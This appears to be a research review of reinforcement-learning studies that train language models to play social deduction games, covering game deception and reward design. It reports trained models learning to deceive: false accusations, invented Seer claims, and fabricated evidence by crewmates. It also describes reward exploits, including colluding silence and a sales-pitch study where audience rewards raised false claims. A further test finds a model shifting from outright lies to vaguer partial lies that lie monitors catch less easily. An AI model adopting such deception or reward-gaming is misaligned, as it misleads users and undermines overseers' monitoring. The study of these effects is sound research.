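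The gains on the trained games are much more dependable. Every run improved, and models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters also ended above 80%. In a wider set of SOCIALGYM games, the improvement came mostly from hidden-role games, and performance on the bluffing games didn't change significantly.

Much of what the majority side learned was simple coordination. In Werewolf, the share of the Seer's speeches that announced an inspection rose from 35% after imitation to 63% after 180 updates, and the share of village votes that were unanimous rose from 35% to 64%. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37. This also worked to some extent in unfamiliar, held-out games, where the majority side's votes hit a hidden player 64% of the time, compared with 47% before.

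### Copied speech and overtraining

The villagers often coordinated by copying each other. In one game the Seer said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted" and that this felt suspicious. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech almost word for word, with Shirley referring to herself by name. The villagers then voted out a werewolf.

Near-copies made up 19% of the model's speeches after imitation, 52% after 120 updates, and 24% after 240. Over the same period, a language model judge's rating of how believable the players were fell from 6.5 out of 10 to 5.5, then returned to 6.5. Copying might spread because a village that repeats its Seer tends to vote together, which wins games, and training rewards every message in a won game, however odd it sounds.

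Training past 180 updates kept improving results on the trained games but worsened them on the held-out ones. Two roles account for all of that decline. Spies in The Resistance won 52 of 60 games after 180 updates and 27 after 240, and Chameleons fell from 58 wins to 40. These drops had little to do with lying. The share of missions on which spies played "fail" fell from 98% to 60%, and the share of caught Chameleons who guessed the secret word fell from 92% to 37%. One caught Chameleon announced "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed "moo", its own clue.

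Researchers call this overfitting, meaning the model becomes so specialised in its training games that it gets worse at others. A developer who watched only the training games would have seen steady progress.

### When the result teaches very little

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They trained one player in each of six games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. The other players were fixed models, and the trained player's role varied from game to game.

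In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. One Night Werewolf finished close to where it had started. Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, a game about matching clues to a hidden murderer, both finished near 0.50 without sustained improvement. Avalon rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler had the highest average, 0.61, but finished at 0.63, so the high score may reflect the game more than learning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that final results alone don't reliably teach social deduction, because a win depends on a player's own choices, but also on its teammates' choices, other players' mistakes and luck.

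They then repeated the Avalon training with the model's role held fixed. A model that always played the Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while models trained as Merlin, the Servant or the Minion (an ordinary evil player) remained erratic. The Assassin's result depends heavily on guessing who Merlin is. The trained Assassin also talked less, making short remarks of agreement during the quests and focusing on the final guess. Training on wins taught the model to read other players in this role because one inference often decided the game, but it taught hardly anything about persuasion.

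These results come from rewards recorded during training, not from a separate test on fixed deals. Several of the reported values are close to multiples of one eighth (0.38, 0.50, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.88), as they would be if each point on the curves averaged only eight games. If so, chance alone would typically shift each average by about 18 percentage points, and a peak of 0.88 followed by 0.38 would mean less than it seems to.

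### Why the two studies disagree

Model size is an unlikely explanation. The recipe of He and colleagues worked at 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the models Zhang and colleagues used fall within that range, at 4 to 14 billion.

The imitation stage is a better candidate, since Zhang and colleagues describe nothing like it. Even without imitation, a model seems to win often enough to learn from its wins. The untrained Qwen3-4B won 33% of its games, and at that rate a model would lose all eight plays of a deal only about 4% of the time if its chances were the same in every deal. At 23%, where the Avalon run began, the figure is 12%. Imitation is more likely to help by making wins more informative than by making them more frequent. It cut incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, so presumably such speeches decided fewer games.

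Imitation alone isn't enough, however. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained models to imitate 17 experienced Werewolf players, using 331 games in which the players had written down their reasoning. These models then played games with a mixed pool of models, and the researchers trained them further by labelling individual moves as good or bad. To test whether labelling individual moves mattered, they also trained a version by labelling every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad.

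| 14-billion-parameter model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.6% |
| Imitation, then moves labelled by the game's result | 45.8% |
| Imitation, then moves labelled one at a time | 54.5% |

The model did no better after training on results than it had after imitation, and possibly did worse. The drop of 3.8 points could be chance if each pairing of models ran for 100 games, as in the study's main tournament.

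Unlike GRPO, this version did not compare plays of the same deal. It therefore treated a villager's sound vote as an example of bad play when the team lost, even if the team was probably going to lose anyway. Comparing eight plays of one deal reduces this problem, because the model's turns count against it only if it did worse than it usually does from that position.

This could also explain some of the trouble in the runs with mixed roles. Zhang and colleagues also used GRPO, but they say each group came from "the same or comparable" game conditions, so the roles may have differed within a group. Suppose evil players win 70% of the time and good players 30%, and a group contains four plays of each. The group's average is 50%, so an evil player with ordinary play looks better than average and a good player with ordinary play looks worse. Keeping the role fixed removes that error. But only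 one of the four fixed roles improved steadily, so varying roles can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of opponent probably matters less for whether a model learns. Both studies trained against fixed models, but He and colleagues also had one model play both teams. After 40 updates, it won 68.6% of the time against Gemma-3-27B, which it had not faced in training, in the games it was trained on. That run later broke down, producing replies that ran to the length limit. None of the runs that trained a single seat broke down this way.

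The number of games is another difference. With 36 deals and eight plays of each, the main run used 288 games for every update, or about 52,000 games in 180 updates. That many games can average out a lot of luck. The evidence is too weak for me to name one cause, but imitation, fair comparisons and a large number of games together make the success less surprising. A run with the same recipe but no imitation stage would help separate the effect of imitation from the other two.

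### How the hidden side's lies changed

To track deception during training, He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the model's public speeches. They gave Sonnet every player's role and private information, but not the winner or how long the model had trained. The table gives the share of the hidden side's speeches with each label.

| Label | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
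|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

The researchers conclude that practice changed how the hidden side deceived, but not how much. They suggest that the model came to prefer accusations that the game's record can't disprove. For example, a spy who says of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious", takes less risk than one who lies about a vote that everybody saw.

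The fall in "known falsehoods" in the second row doesn't mean that the model told fewer lies, because a spy who calls a loyal player suspicious is usually lying too, under the definition used earlier. That row also leaves out Undercover, where hidden players described the other side's word as their own in half of their speeches after 180 updates. The rows can't be added up, because one speech can have several labels, but they give no evidence that deception declined overall.

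Copying accounts for some of the false accusations. In one game of Chameleon, the trained model repeated a Citizen's clue, "wool", and then repeated the others' accusation of Laura, whose clue had been "south". The group voted out Laura, who was innocent. Repeating an honest player's mistake is an easy way to blend in. But the hidden side had almost stopped copying its opponents by 240 updates, when false accusations peaked, so copying can't explain the whole rise.

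The hidden side's improvement also depended on its opponent. Between imitation and 180 updates, its win rate over all six games rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B, the training opponent, but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained against. With 360 games per measurement, the test could have missed a gain of up to about seven points, but not one as large as the 22 points gained against Gemma. The majority side improved by nearly the same amount against both opponents, from 44.4% to 61.1% against Gemma and from 40.8% to 57.2% against Qwen.

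He and colleagues infer that the learned deception was adapted to the training opponent. That is plausible, although these wins also depend on kills, votes and guesses. It makes sense that coordination would carry over better, since a village that shares information and votes together depends little on how its opponents behave, while a false accusation works only if the listeners believe it.

Training against varied opponents may help. When Ye and colleagues trained their model only against copies of itself, it won 62% of games against the imitation model it started from but 44% against GPT-4o. The version trained with the mixed pool won 63% against GPT-4o. A larger version with 72 billion parameters won seven of ten games as the werewolves against experienced human players. Ten games is a small sample, and this model learned from labels on individual moves, but the result suggests that training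 among models can produce a model that beats people as the werewolves.

Other training has produced bolder lies. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's statements into a few clusters, each representing a strategy such as "claim to be the Seer". They used a game-solving algorithm to find which strategies worked in which situations, then trained the model to favour statements that fit those strategies. They repeated this three times. The reward depended mostly on the result, with 300 points for a win and −300 for a loss, plus small additions for surviving and voting well.

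At first, some of the werewolves' statements accidentally revealed their role. Those statements disappeared, and the werewolves began claiming to be the Seer with invented inspection results, or defending each other while directing suspicion at somebody else. Their win rate against the final version of the model rose from 54% to 63% and then 73%. In a game without special roles, two werewolves among seven players would win 92% of the time if everyone voted at random, so even 73% doesn't prove that the werewolves lied persuasively. Xu and colleagues added a cluster in each round, so the growth in the number of strategies was partly built in, and the content of the new strategies is more informative than their number.

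In that game, players who are voted out don't reveal their roles, so an invented inspection is hard to disprove unless the real Seer speaks up. The Werewolves learned to fabricate claims, whereas the hidden players in He and colleagues' work learned to insinuate. Both results are consistent with a reward that favours whichever false statements the other players can't check.

### The same model outside the games

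He and colleagues also ran their model through AI-LieDar, a test published in 2025 in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. GPT-6-Luna played the human in 290 conversations and judged whether the assistant had told the truth, lied partially by concealing something or being vague, or stated an outright falsehood.

| Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
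|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Practice in games of deception didn't significantly change how often the model answered truthfully, but it did change how the model avoided telling the truth. Outright falsehoods (last column) fell from 47% to 31%, while partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. Read alone, the first change would suggest that the model had become more honest, and the second that it had become less honest.

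Whether a vague answer is better than a false one depends on the listener. A careful customer can ask again after a vague answer, but may stop asking after hearing "there are no known issues." However, vagueness is harder for anyone monitoring a model for lies to catch and to prove afterwards, and a monitor that checked only for false statements would have recorded steady progress.

The change resembles the one in the games, and He and colleagues treat it as the same preference appearing in a new setting, but the evidence for that is suggestive at best. The largest fall in falsehoods comes from the overtrained version, and at 180 updates, the point used for the main results, they had fallen by only 6.5 points. The trained model also failed to act on about 4% of its turns. Imitation alone had already cut falsehoods by more than 15 points while making the replies about half as long, so changes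 in style can affect this test a good deal.

As a control, researchers could train the same model for the same length of time on majority-side seats only, or on games without hidden roles. If partial lies rose just as much, learning to deceive in games could not be the reason. A rise only after hidden-side training would be much stronger evidence that the habit had spread beyond the games.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

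Players of Werewolf expect to be lied to, and the rules nearly force a werewolf to lie. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition where neither is true. Their models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and were told to stay truthful.

For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, who each picked the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. This is close to the imitation stage described above, except that the model wrote the winning examples itself. GPT-4o then checked the trained model's texts against the source material. The gain in the table is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version.

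| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | +6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | +2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | +4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | +5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | +2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, which supports the worry that rewarding models for winning an audience encourages false claims even when the instructions forbid them. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, produced the same pattern, including the exception.

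El and Zou describe this as a bargain in which models win by giving up alignment, but the table doesn't show a consistent relation between the two. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, while its false claims rose by more than half. Llama gained the most in sales, with hardly any more false claims. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods, so the pairing makes the relation look more consistent than it is.

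Some of the false claims may not be deception, either. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. It may have been filling a gap with a likely detail, as language models often do, without representing the claim as false. That difference is very important for judging whether training teaches models to deceive, even though it hardly matters to a buyer.

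The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so an invented detail could win their votes without their being able to detect it. Villagers in Werewolf can check some claims against the voting record and what the Seer learns. Showing some customers the description before they chose would test how much of the rise in false claims depends on the audience being unable to check them.

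## Extra rewards for events during the game

A seven-player game of Werewolf can contain 16 decisions by the end of the first day: four secret choices at night, six speeches and six votes. A terminal reward treats all of one player's decisions alike. Credit assignment is the task of working out which of those decisions deserve the credit.

Developers can have the model play more games so that luck averages out. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that games can supply as much data as a developer wants, but that a neural network trained for that long easily overfits, as the model of He and colleagues did after 180 updates. Developers can also use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards during the game, such as one for a correct vote. The model then learns sooner which decisions help, but it may also learn to collect the small rewards even when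 doing so makes it less likely to win.

### Rewards that cancel out

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards avoid this problem.

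Klassen (2016) gives a small numerical example in lecture slides that share the paper's title. The rider loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1. The rider can then go back and forth indefinitely, gaining 1 point per round trip, and eventually earn more than by reaching the goal.

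The solution of Ng and colleagues is to assign each state of the game a number, called its potential and written Φ, and to reward changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the state before a step and *s′* is the state after it. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, shrinks a reward for every step the player waits for it. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3, so circling gains nothing. Ng and colleagues prove that the best policy with these rewards is also the best policy without them. They also prove that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every task.

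The same cancellation happens in a four-step game of Werewolf. Suppose the werewolves' potential is 5 points for each dead villager and returns to zero when the game ends, and that γ is 1.

| Step | Game the werewolves win | Extra reward | Game the werewolves lose | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First night | They kill a villager (0 to 5) | +5 | The Doctor saves the victim (0 to 0) | 0 |
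| First vote | The village exiles a villager (5 to 10) | +5 | The village exiles a werewolf (0 to 0) | 0 |
| Second night | The Doctor saves the victim (10 to 10) | 0 | The werewolf kills a villager (0 to 5) | +5 |
| Second vote | The village exiles a villager (10 to 0) | −10 | The village exiles the last werewolf (5 to 0) | −5 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

The sum adds each potential along the way once and subtracts it once, so only the starting potential remains, and no decision can change that. With γ at 0.95, the first kill earns 4.75 points instead of 5, and the uneventful second night in the winning game subtracts half a point, but the discounted total is still zero. The potential must return to zero at the end, because otherwise the werewolves would keep 15 points in the first game and 5 in the second.

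These rewards can speed up learning because they arrive before the game ends. If the training method evaluates each step, the model can learn from the first night's reward that a kill helps. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the expected score from each state, which in Werewolf would depend on the chance of winning.

However, potential-based rewards don't help every method. He and colleagues used GRPO to compare eight plays by subtracting the group's average reward from each play's reward. With γ at 1, potential-based rewards add the same constant to all eight plays, so the subtraction removes it. Other event rewards would let GRPO learn even when all eight plays lose, since one play may contain more kills than another. But they would change the objective by rewarding some losses more than others.

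### When several players learn

The proof of Ng and colleagues covers a single learner in an environment that doesn't adapt. In a game with several learners, each player's best policy depends on what the others do. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) therefore looks at Nash equilibria, sets of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If the other players' policies stay fixed, potential-based rewards change the value of all of a player's options by the same amount, so the set of equilibria stays the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves this separately for games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, as between allies in Diplomacy.

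The result requires the rewards to use the same discount factor as the training program and the potential to depend only on the state. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, add that the earlier proofs assume a state's potential stays the same throughout training. The 2011 proof also assumes that players can see the whole state, which they can't in Werewolf. However, Devlin and Kudenko argue that a similar result holds for potentials based on what each player observes.

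The proof doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Devlin and Kudenko show this with a game for two learners. The first can choose a safe route worth 9 points, or a risky one on which both earn 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without extra rewards, the pair learned to coordinate on the risky route in 72% of runs. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, while a misleading one lowered it to 0%, and the pair took the safe route instead. When Devlin and Kudenko gave 30 points for choosing different actions on the risky route and never took them back, the pair learned to do so, which isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

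Even a correctly built potential could therefore change how much a trained model deceives. A village might settle on a convention in which the Seer speaks at once or one in which the Seer hides. If both are equilibria, the extra rewards could influence which one training reaches.

### A reward table for Werewolf

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used event rewards that don't have this form. The researchers started from the observation that language models favour certain actions for no good reason. When asked to play rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 explained in all 100 games that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often.

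Their agent therefore leaves the final choice to a second, much smaller network. At each turn, GPT-3.5 guesses every player's role and rates how much to trust each one. It then proposes three different actions, which may be statements, votes or night actions, and the small network picks one. Reinforcement learning trains only this network. In each training game, four players used the current network and three were agents from a pool. The pool contained earlier versions of the network, as well as language models told to play in a certain style, such as "quiet follower".

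The table below lists the rewards in the paper's appendix. A side's expected reward from the result is 200*p* − 100, where *p* is its chance of winning, so each point of extra reward is worth as much as a half-percentage-point increase in that chance. The last column shows whether each one rewards werewolves for deception.

| Event | Each werewolf | Village side | Equivalent chance of winning | Rewards deception? |
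|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | ±100 | ±100 | – | Indirectly |
| Werewolves kill someone | +5 | −5 each | 2.5 points | No |
| Seer finds a werewolf | −2 | Seer +2 | 1 point | Indirectly |
| Doctor saves a victim | −5 | Doctor +5 | 2.5 points | No |
| Village exiles a werewolf | −5 | −5 each | 2.5 points | Indirectly |
| Village exiles one of its own | +5 | −5 each | 2.5 points | Indirectly |
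| A player votes for a werewolf | −1 | Voter +1 | 0.5 points | Indirectly |
| A player votes for a villager | +1 | Voter −1 | 0.5 points | Indirectly |

Abstaining from a vote brings no extra reward. The −5 for villagers who exile a werewolf is probably a misprint for +5, since villagers are supposed to exile werewolves.

The learned network helped the agent win more often. Against the full agent, a version in which GPT-3.5 chose among its own proposals won 23% of games as the village and 61% as the werewolves, compared with 30% and 70% for the full agent. In games with six human players, the agent won 36% as a villager and 67% as a werewolf, close to the 38% and 66% of a human in the same seat. Each of those figures comes from 100 games, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to about 13 points.

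Much of the improvement came from votes and night actions. When the network controlled only those, and GPT-3.5 chose its own statements, the agent won 28% of its games as the village and 66% as the werewolves. When the network also chose among statements, the win rate rose by 2 points for the village and 4 for the werewolves, both small enough to be chance.

### What a kill is worth

At the exchange rate in the table, a werewolf should accept a drop of up to 2.5 percentage points in its chance of winning to gain 5 extra points. Xu and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.95, which makes early rewards more valuable relative to the final result. If each of a werewolf's own decisions counts as a step and the game ends six steps later, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 200 points to 147, so 5 points now are worth 3.4 percentage points in the chance of winning.

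But rewards for kills can add the same total to every win. The game starts with five villagers and two werewolves, and the werewolves win when the villagers' lead of three falls to zero. Each death on the village side lowers the lead by one and earns the werewolves 5 points, while each exile of a werewolf raises it by one and takes 5 points away. Without discounting, a werewolf that survives to win therefore always collects 15 points from deaths and exiles. These rewards distort its choices only through the games it loses, where it keeps the points for everyone it killed.

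Suppose one werewolf faces four opponents and expects the village to exile it the next day unless it kills the Seer, whom the Doctor protects 90% of the time. If it succeeds, it has a 40% chance of winning. If the Doctor saves the Seer, it has none. It could instead kill an unprotected villager, which leaves it a 1% chance. Leaving out discounting and the small rewards for votes and inspections, the averages are:

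| Target | Chance of winning | Reward for the result | Event rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seer | 4% | −92.0 | −8.4 | −100.4 |
| An ordinary villager | 1% | −98.0 | +0.2 | −97.9 |

The werewolf earns more points by killing the villager, although this cuts its chance of winning by three quarters. If it attacks the Seer, it usually loses 5 points because the Seer is saved and another 5 because it is exiled, whereas the points for killing the villager offset the exile penalty.

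The example also shows why the table isn't potential-based. The entries for deaths and exiles follow the changes in a potential, with 5 points for each step towards parity, but the program never subtracts the accumulated total at the end and leaves out the discount factor in the formula for F. Rewards for saves, inspections and votes accumulate. The rules allow the Seer to inspect the same player on several nights, so if the program rewarded every inspection, a Seer could earn 2 points a night by rechecking a known werewolf, much as the bicycle earned points by circling. In practice, the village would usually exile that werewolf first.

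These rewards are all small compared with the 200-point difference between winning and losing, so they should matter mostly in close decisions and in games that a side is already losing. Xu and colleagues added them to speed up training but didn't train a version without them, so their results don't show how much faster the network learned or whether it gave up wins for kills. Training it once on the game's result alone and once with a proper potential would answer both questions.

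### Which entries reward deception

None of the rewards in the table encourages deception directly, since none depends on a player saying something false or on someone else believing it. A reward can also encourage deception indirectly if deceiving makes the rewarded event more likely, as with wrong votes. A werewolf can earn those points by lying about a villager, but it also earns them when the villagers misjudge each other without its help.

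Werewolves can kill at night without deceiving anyone, so a larger reward for night kills would mostly teach them to choose unprotected victims. Rewards tied to the Seer's finds encourage deception less than rewards tied to votes, because seeming innocent may help a werewolf avoid inspection but doesn't guarantee it.

The reward for saves can encourage deception on the village's side. Under these rules, the Doctor may protect themselves every night, so a Doctor who falsely claims to be the Seer can draw an attack, survive it and earn 5 points. The lie may also help the village, but the reward gives the Doctor a reason to tell it even when it doesn't improve the village's chances.

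The 5-point loss for an exiled werewolf did not always stop the trained agent from sacrificing a partner to protect its cover. In one game, it voted for a partner whom the Seer had accused. The werewolves recover the 5 points if they win, because the partner's exile means that one more villager has to die first.

Xu and colleagues set different rewards in their 2025 study, which sorted statements into clusters. Winning and losing were 600 points apart, and a villager gained 20 points for a correct vote and lost 20 for a wrong one. A correct vote was therefore worth 6.7 percentage points of winning chance more than a wrong one, which strongly rewards reading other players well. Werewolves received nothing for individual wrong votes and only 5 points, equivalent to 0.8 percentage points, when an opponent was exiled.

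That table also gave players 5 points for each round they survived, which can reward players on the majority side for withholding information. Suppose a Seer announces a finding, dies that night and misses two rounds. The Seer loses 10 points, so the announcement has to raise the village's chance of winning by more than 1.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for that player.

### Quests, approvals and Merlin

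Avalon also has natural places for event rewards, but researchers have guided its players in other ways too. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, which plays five-player Avalon without conversation. DeepRole combines a game-solving algorithm with neural networks trained through self-play to estimate each side's chance of winning from mid-game positions. It outperformed human players as both a teammate and an opponent.

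*Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (2022) proposes combining general learning methods with hand-made features that describe the game. In *Planning without Search* (2025), a language model playing Merlin drafts a plan, a critic trained on data assesses the good or bad outcomes it might lead to, and the model then revises the plan. Zhang and colleagues gave no such guidance.

A hypothetical example shows what event rewards could do in this game. Winning is worth 100 points and losing −100, as in Werewolf, and each quest gives 10 points to the side it helps and takes 10 from the other. On the first quest, an evil player can play "fail" or play "success" to look loyal. Suppose playing "fail" leads to a 50% chance of winning, always by three quests to none, and playing "success" leads to a 52% chance, always by three to one. All losses are by three to one, and the Assassin's guess does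 not affect the result.

fail at once: 0.50 × 130 − 0.50 × 120 = 5.0

wait: 0.52 × 120 − 0.48 × 120 = 4.8

An evil player earns more by failing the quest, even though waiting and pretending to be loyal wins more often. In this case, the event reward discourages this deception and makes the evil side win less often.

Quest rewards could also lead the good side to use Merlin too openly, but only if they were very large. In the earlier example, a Merlin who disguised his knowledge as hunches completed the quests 60% of the time and won 40% of games, while an open Merlin always completed them and always lost. The bonus for completing the quests would have to exceed 200 points for openness to score better, but at 10 points per quest it is only 30.

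Rewarding a leader whenever the players approve their team encourages the leader to influence the other players, honestly or not. An evil leader may win approval by seeming trustworthy, which usually takes deception. The leader could also propose a team of good players, which would earn the reward but let the good side win the quest.

Naming Merlin tests social reading, and rewarding it doesn't reward the Assassin for deceiving anyone. But the win condition already rewards a correct guess, so a bonus makes winning by assassination more valuable than winning by failed quests. With a 20-point bonus and no other event rewards, a certain win on quests is worth 100 points, while a 95% chance of naming Merlin is worth 0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 100 = 109. An evil side with that much confidence would let the good side finish its quests, and would lose one game in 20 that it could have won. Penalizing Merlin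 when the Assassin names him would reward concealment, which he can achieve by misleading the evil players or just by saying little.

A potential based on the chance of winning would avoid these distortions. Networks like DeepRole's could estimate that chance, as long as the developers froze the networks during training and set the potential to zero at the end of the game. An evil player who let the first quest succeed would then lose points only if that lowered the estimated chance of winning, and would get them back by the end. The reward would not change the incentive for deception that the win condition creates, so an evil player who wins more often by seeming loyal would still benefit from doing so.

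## Extra rewards for changing beliefs and votes

A reward for a kill, a vote or a failed quest encourages deception only when deceiving makes that event more likely. Researchers have also rewarded players for changing what others believe. A werewolf can then earn points just for being trusted, even in a game it loses, while a villager can earn points for convincing the others of something true. The behavior this reward encourages therefore depends on who receives it and how the program measures a belief.

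### Paying werewolves to pass as someone else

In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play nine-player Werewolf with three werewolves, three villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter. A language model reduces each speech to a code that records who claimed which role and who accused whom. A smaller network, the Thinker, takes these codes as input and outputs the agent's actions and a coded message, which a language model then puts into words. The researchers trained the Thinker on 18,800 recorded games between people and with reinforcement learning.

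The Thinker also estimates every player's role. When the good players' estimates of a werewolf's role change, the werewolf receives

4 × change for Seer + 2 × change for Witch + 1 × change for Hunter or villager

where each change is in a probability summed over the good players. Suppose one good player thinks someone is 60% likely to be a werewolf and 10% likely to be the Seer, and a false claim changes these figures to 20% and 50%. The werewolf earns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points. If five players react this way, it earns 8 points, as much as the whole difference between winning (+4) and losing (−4).

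This reward directly encourages deception, because the werewolf earns it when others come to believe something false. The same table gives half a point to any player who claims a good role, which rewards villagers for telling the truth and werewolves for lying. It also gives a point to anyone who announces a vote and then casts it. This encourages players to do what they say, but a werewolf can earn the point by announcing and casting a vote against someone it knows to be innocent.

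The good side's rewards mostly favour accuracy. A good player gains 2 points for correctly naming a werewolf in a speech and loses 2 for naming the wrong player. The same amounts apply to votes. Winning and losing are 4 points apart for this side, so voting correctly instead of wrongly once changes a player's reward as much as winning the game instead of losing it.

Werewolves earned the largest reward for deception by passing as the Seer, but they stopped claiming that role when Wu and colleagues let the weight on imitating humans fall to zero. They passed as villagers instead. The researchers explain that the Seer is hard to fake. A werewolf earns the higher rate only if others believe the claim, so the safer lie of passing as a villager can be worth more, even at a quarter of the rate. The researchers kept a little imitation in the training so that werewolves would still claim to be the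 Seer.

Adding the Thinker raised GPT-3.5's win rate as a werewolf from 53.4% to 68.6% and GPT-4's from 73.6% to 78.4%. These comparisons test the whole network, so they don't show how much the reward for being believed contributed. The network was also trained on the beliefs of other programs. In games with one human player, the GPT-4 version won 65.0% of the time as a werewolf, and people often found the werewolves suspicious because they voted as a group. The other players in those games were all strong versions of the agent, which could account for part of the drop from 78.4%.

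### Suspicion that rises and falls

A reward for lowering suspicion is easy to design badly. Suppose the program rewards a werewolf for each fall in the villagers' average suspicion of it but doesn't penalize rises. If suspicion rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and falls back, twice, the werewolf gets 0.4 for each fall, or 0.8 in total, although the villagers end up as suspicious as they began. A werewolf that lowers suspicion from 0.2 to 0.1 gets only 0.1. Training would therefore favour saying something incriminating and then explaining it away.

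Charging for rises as well fixes this:

−0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0

The quieter werewolf still earns 0.1, which is now the higher reward. Wu and colleagues count changes in both directions and don't discount later rewards, so a change that is later fully reversed earns nothing overall. Their reward isn't potential-based, however, because a werewolf keeps the points for whatever trust it still has when the game ends.

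Counting both directions can still fail if the program counts only changes that follow the player's own messages. Suppose each rise follows a villager's accusation and each fall follows the werewolf's reply. The werewolf earns 0.8 again because the program doesn't subtract the rises, so it can gain by provoking accusations. Counting every change, no matter who spoke, removes that opportunity but also penalizes the werewolf for accusations it did nothing to cause.

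### Asking the crewmates what they think

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measures beliefs by surveying the players. In its game, based on Among Us, four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms and talk when someone reports a body. Before the discussion and between messages, the program prompts each living crewmate to say whom they would vote for, and records the probability that the crewmate's 1.5-billion-parameter model assigns to the real impostor.

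The program knows the right answer, so it can train crewmates to infer it directly, without waiting for the result of the game. At each survey, the model's error is

listening loss = −log(probability given to the real impostor)

A crewmate who assigns a 25% probability to the actual impostor has a loss of 1.39, and one who assigns 90% has a loss of 0.11. Training to lower this loss teaches the model to draw conclusions from what it saw and heard.

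For speaking, the program rewards the player who has just sent a message:

speaking reward = crewmates' summed belief in the real impostor after the message − the same sum before it

If three crewmates assign the true impostor probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% before a crewmate's message and 50%, 60% and 40% after it, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. The sign is reversed for impostors, so they earn points when crewmates become less sure who the impostor is. Because each change is credited to the latest speaker, impostors could in principle gain reward by provoking accusations and answering them. They learned to respond to accusations by accusing someone else, but that also helps them survive, so it isn't evidence that they exploited the reward.

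Crewmates trained with both the listening loss and the speaking reward won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on winning and completing tasks. Most of the gain came from listening, and Sarkar and colleagues say the speaking reward added relatively little. Without the listening loss, even a model that had already learned to identify impostors soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. Once crewmates listened well, they often shared their suspicions without a separate reward for speaking, so their messages were already useful.

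The trained crewmates also lied, often making up evidence to get the real impostor ejected. The speaking reward allows this because it depends on whether listeners reach the right conclusion, and an invented sighting can persuade them as much as a real one. Rewarding crewmates for making others' beliefs more accurate therefore taught them some deception, even though their side benefits from the truth.

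When all the crewmates learned together, they found another shortcut. They stayed silent during discussions and then voted out whoever had spoken, which could only be the impostor. This won nearly every game against impostors that hadn't adapted. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's model frozen, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention. With that change, crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games against impostors trained to beat them.

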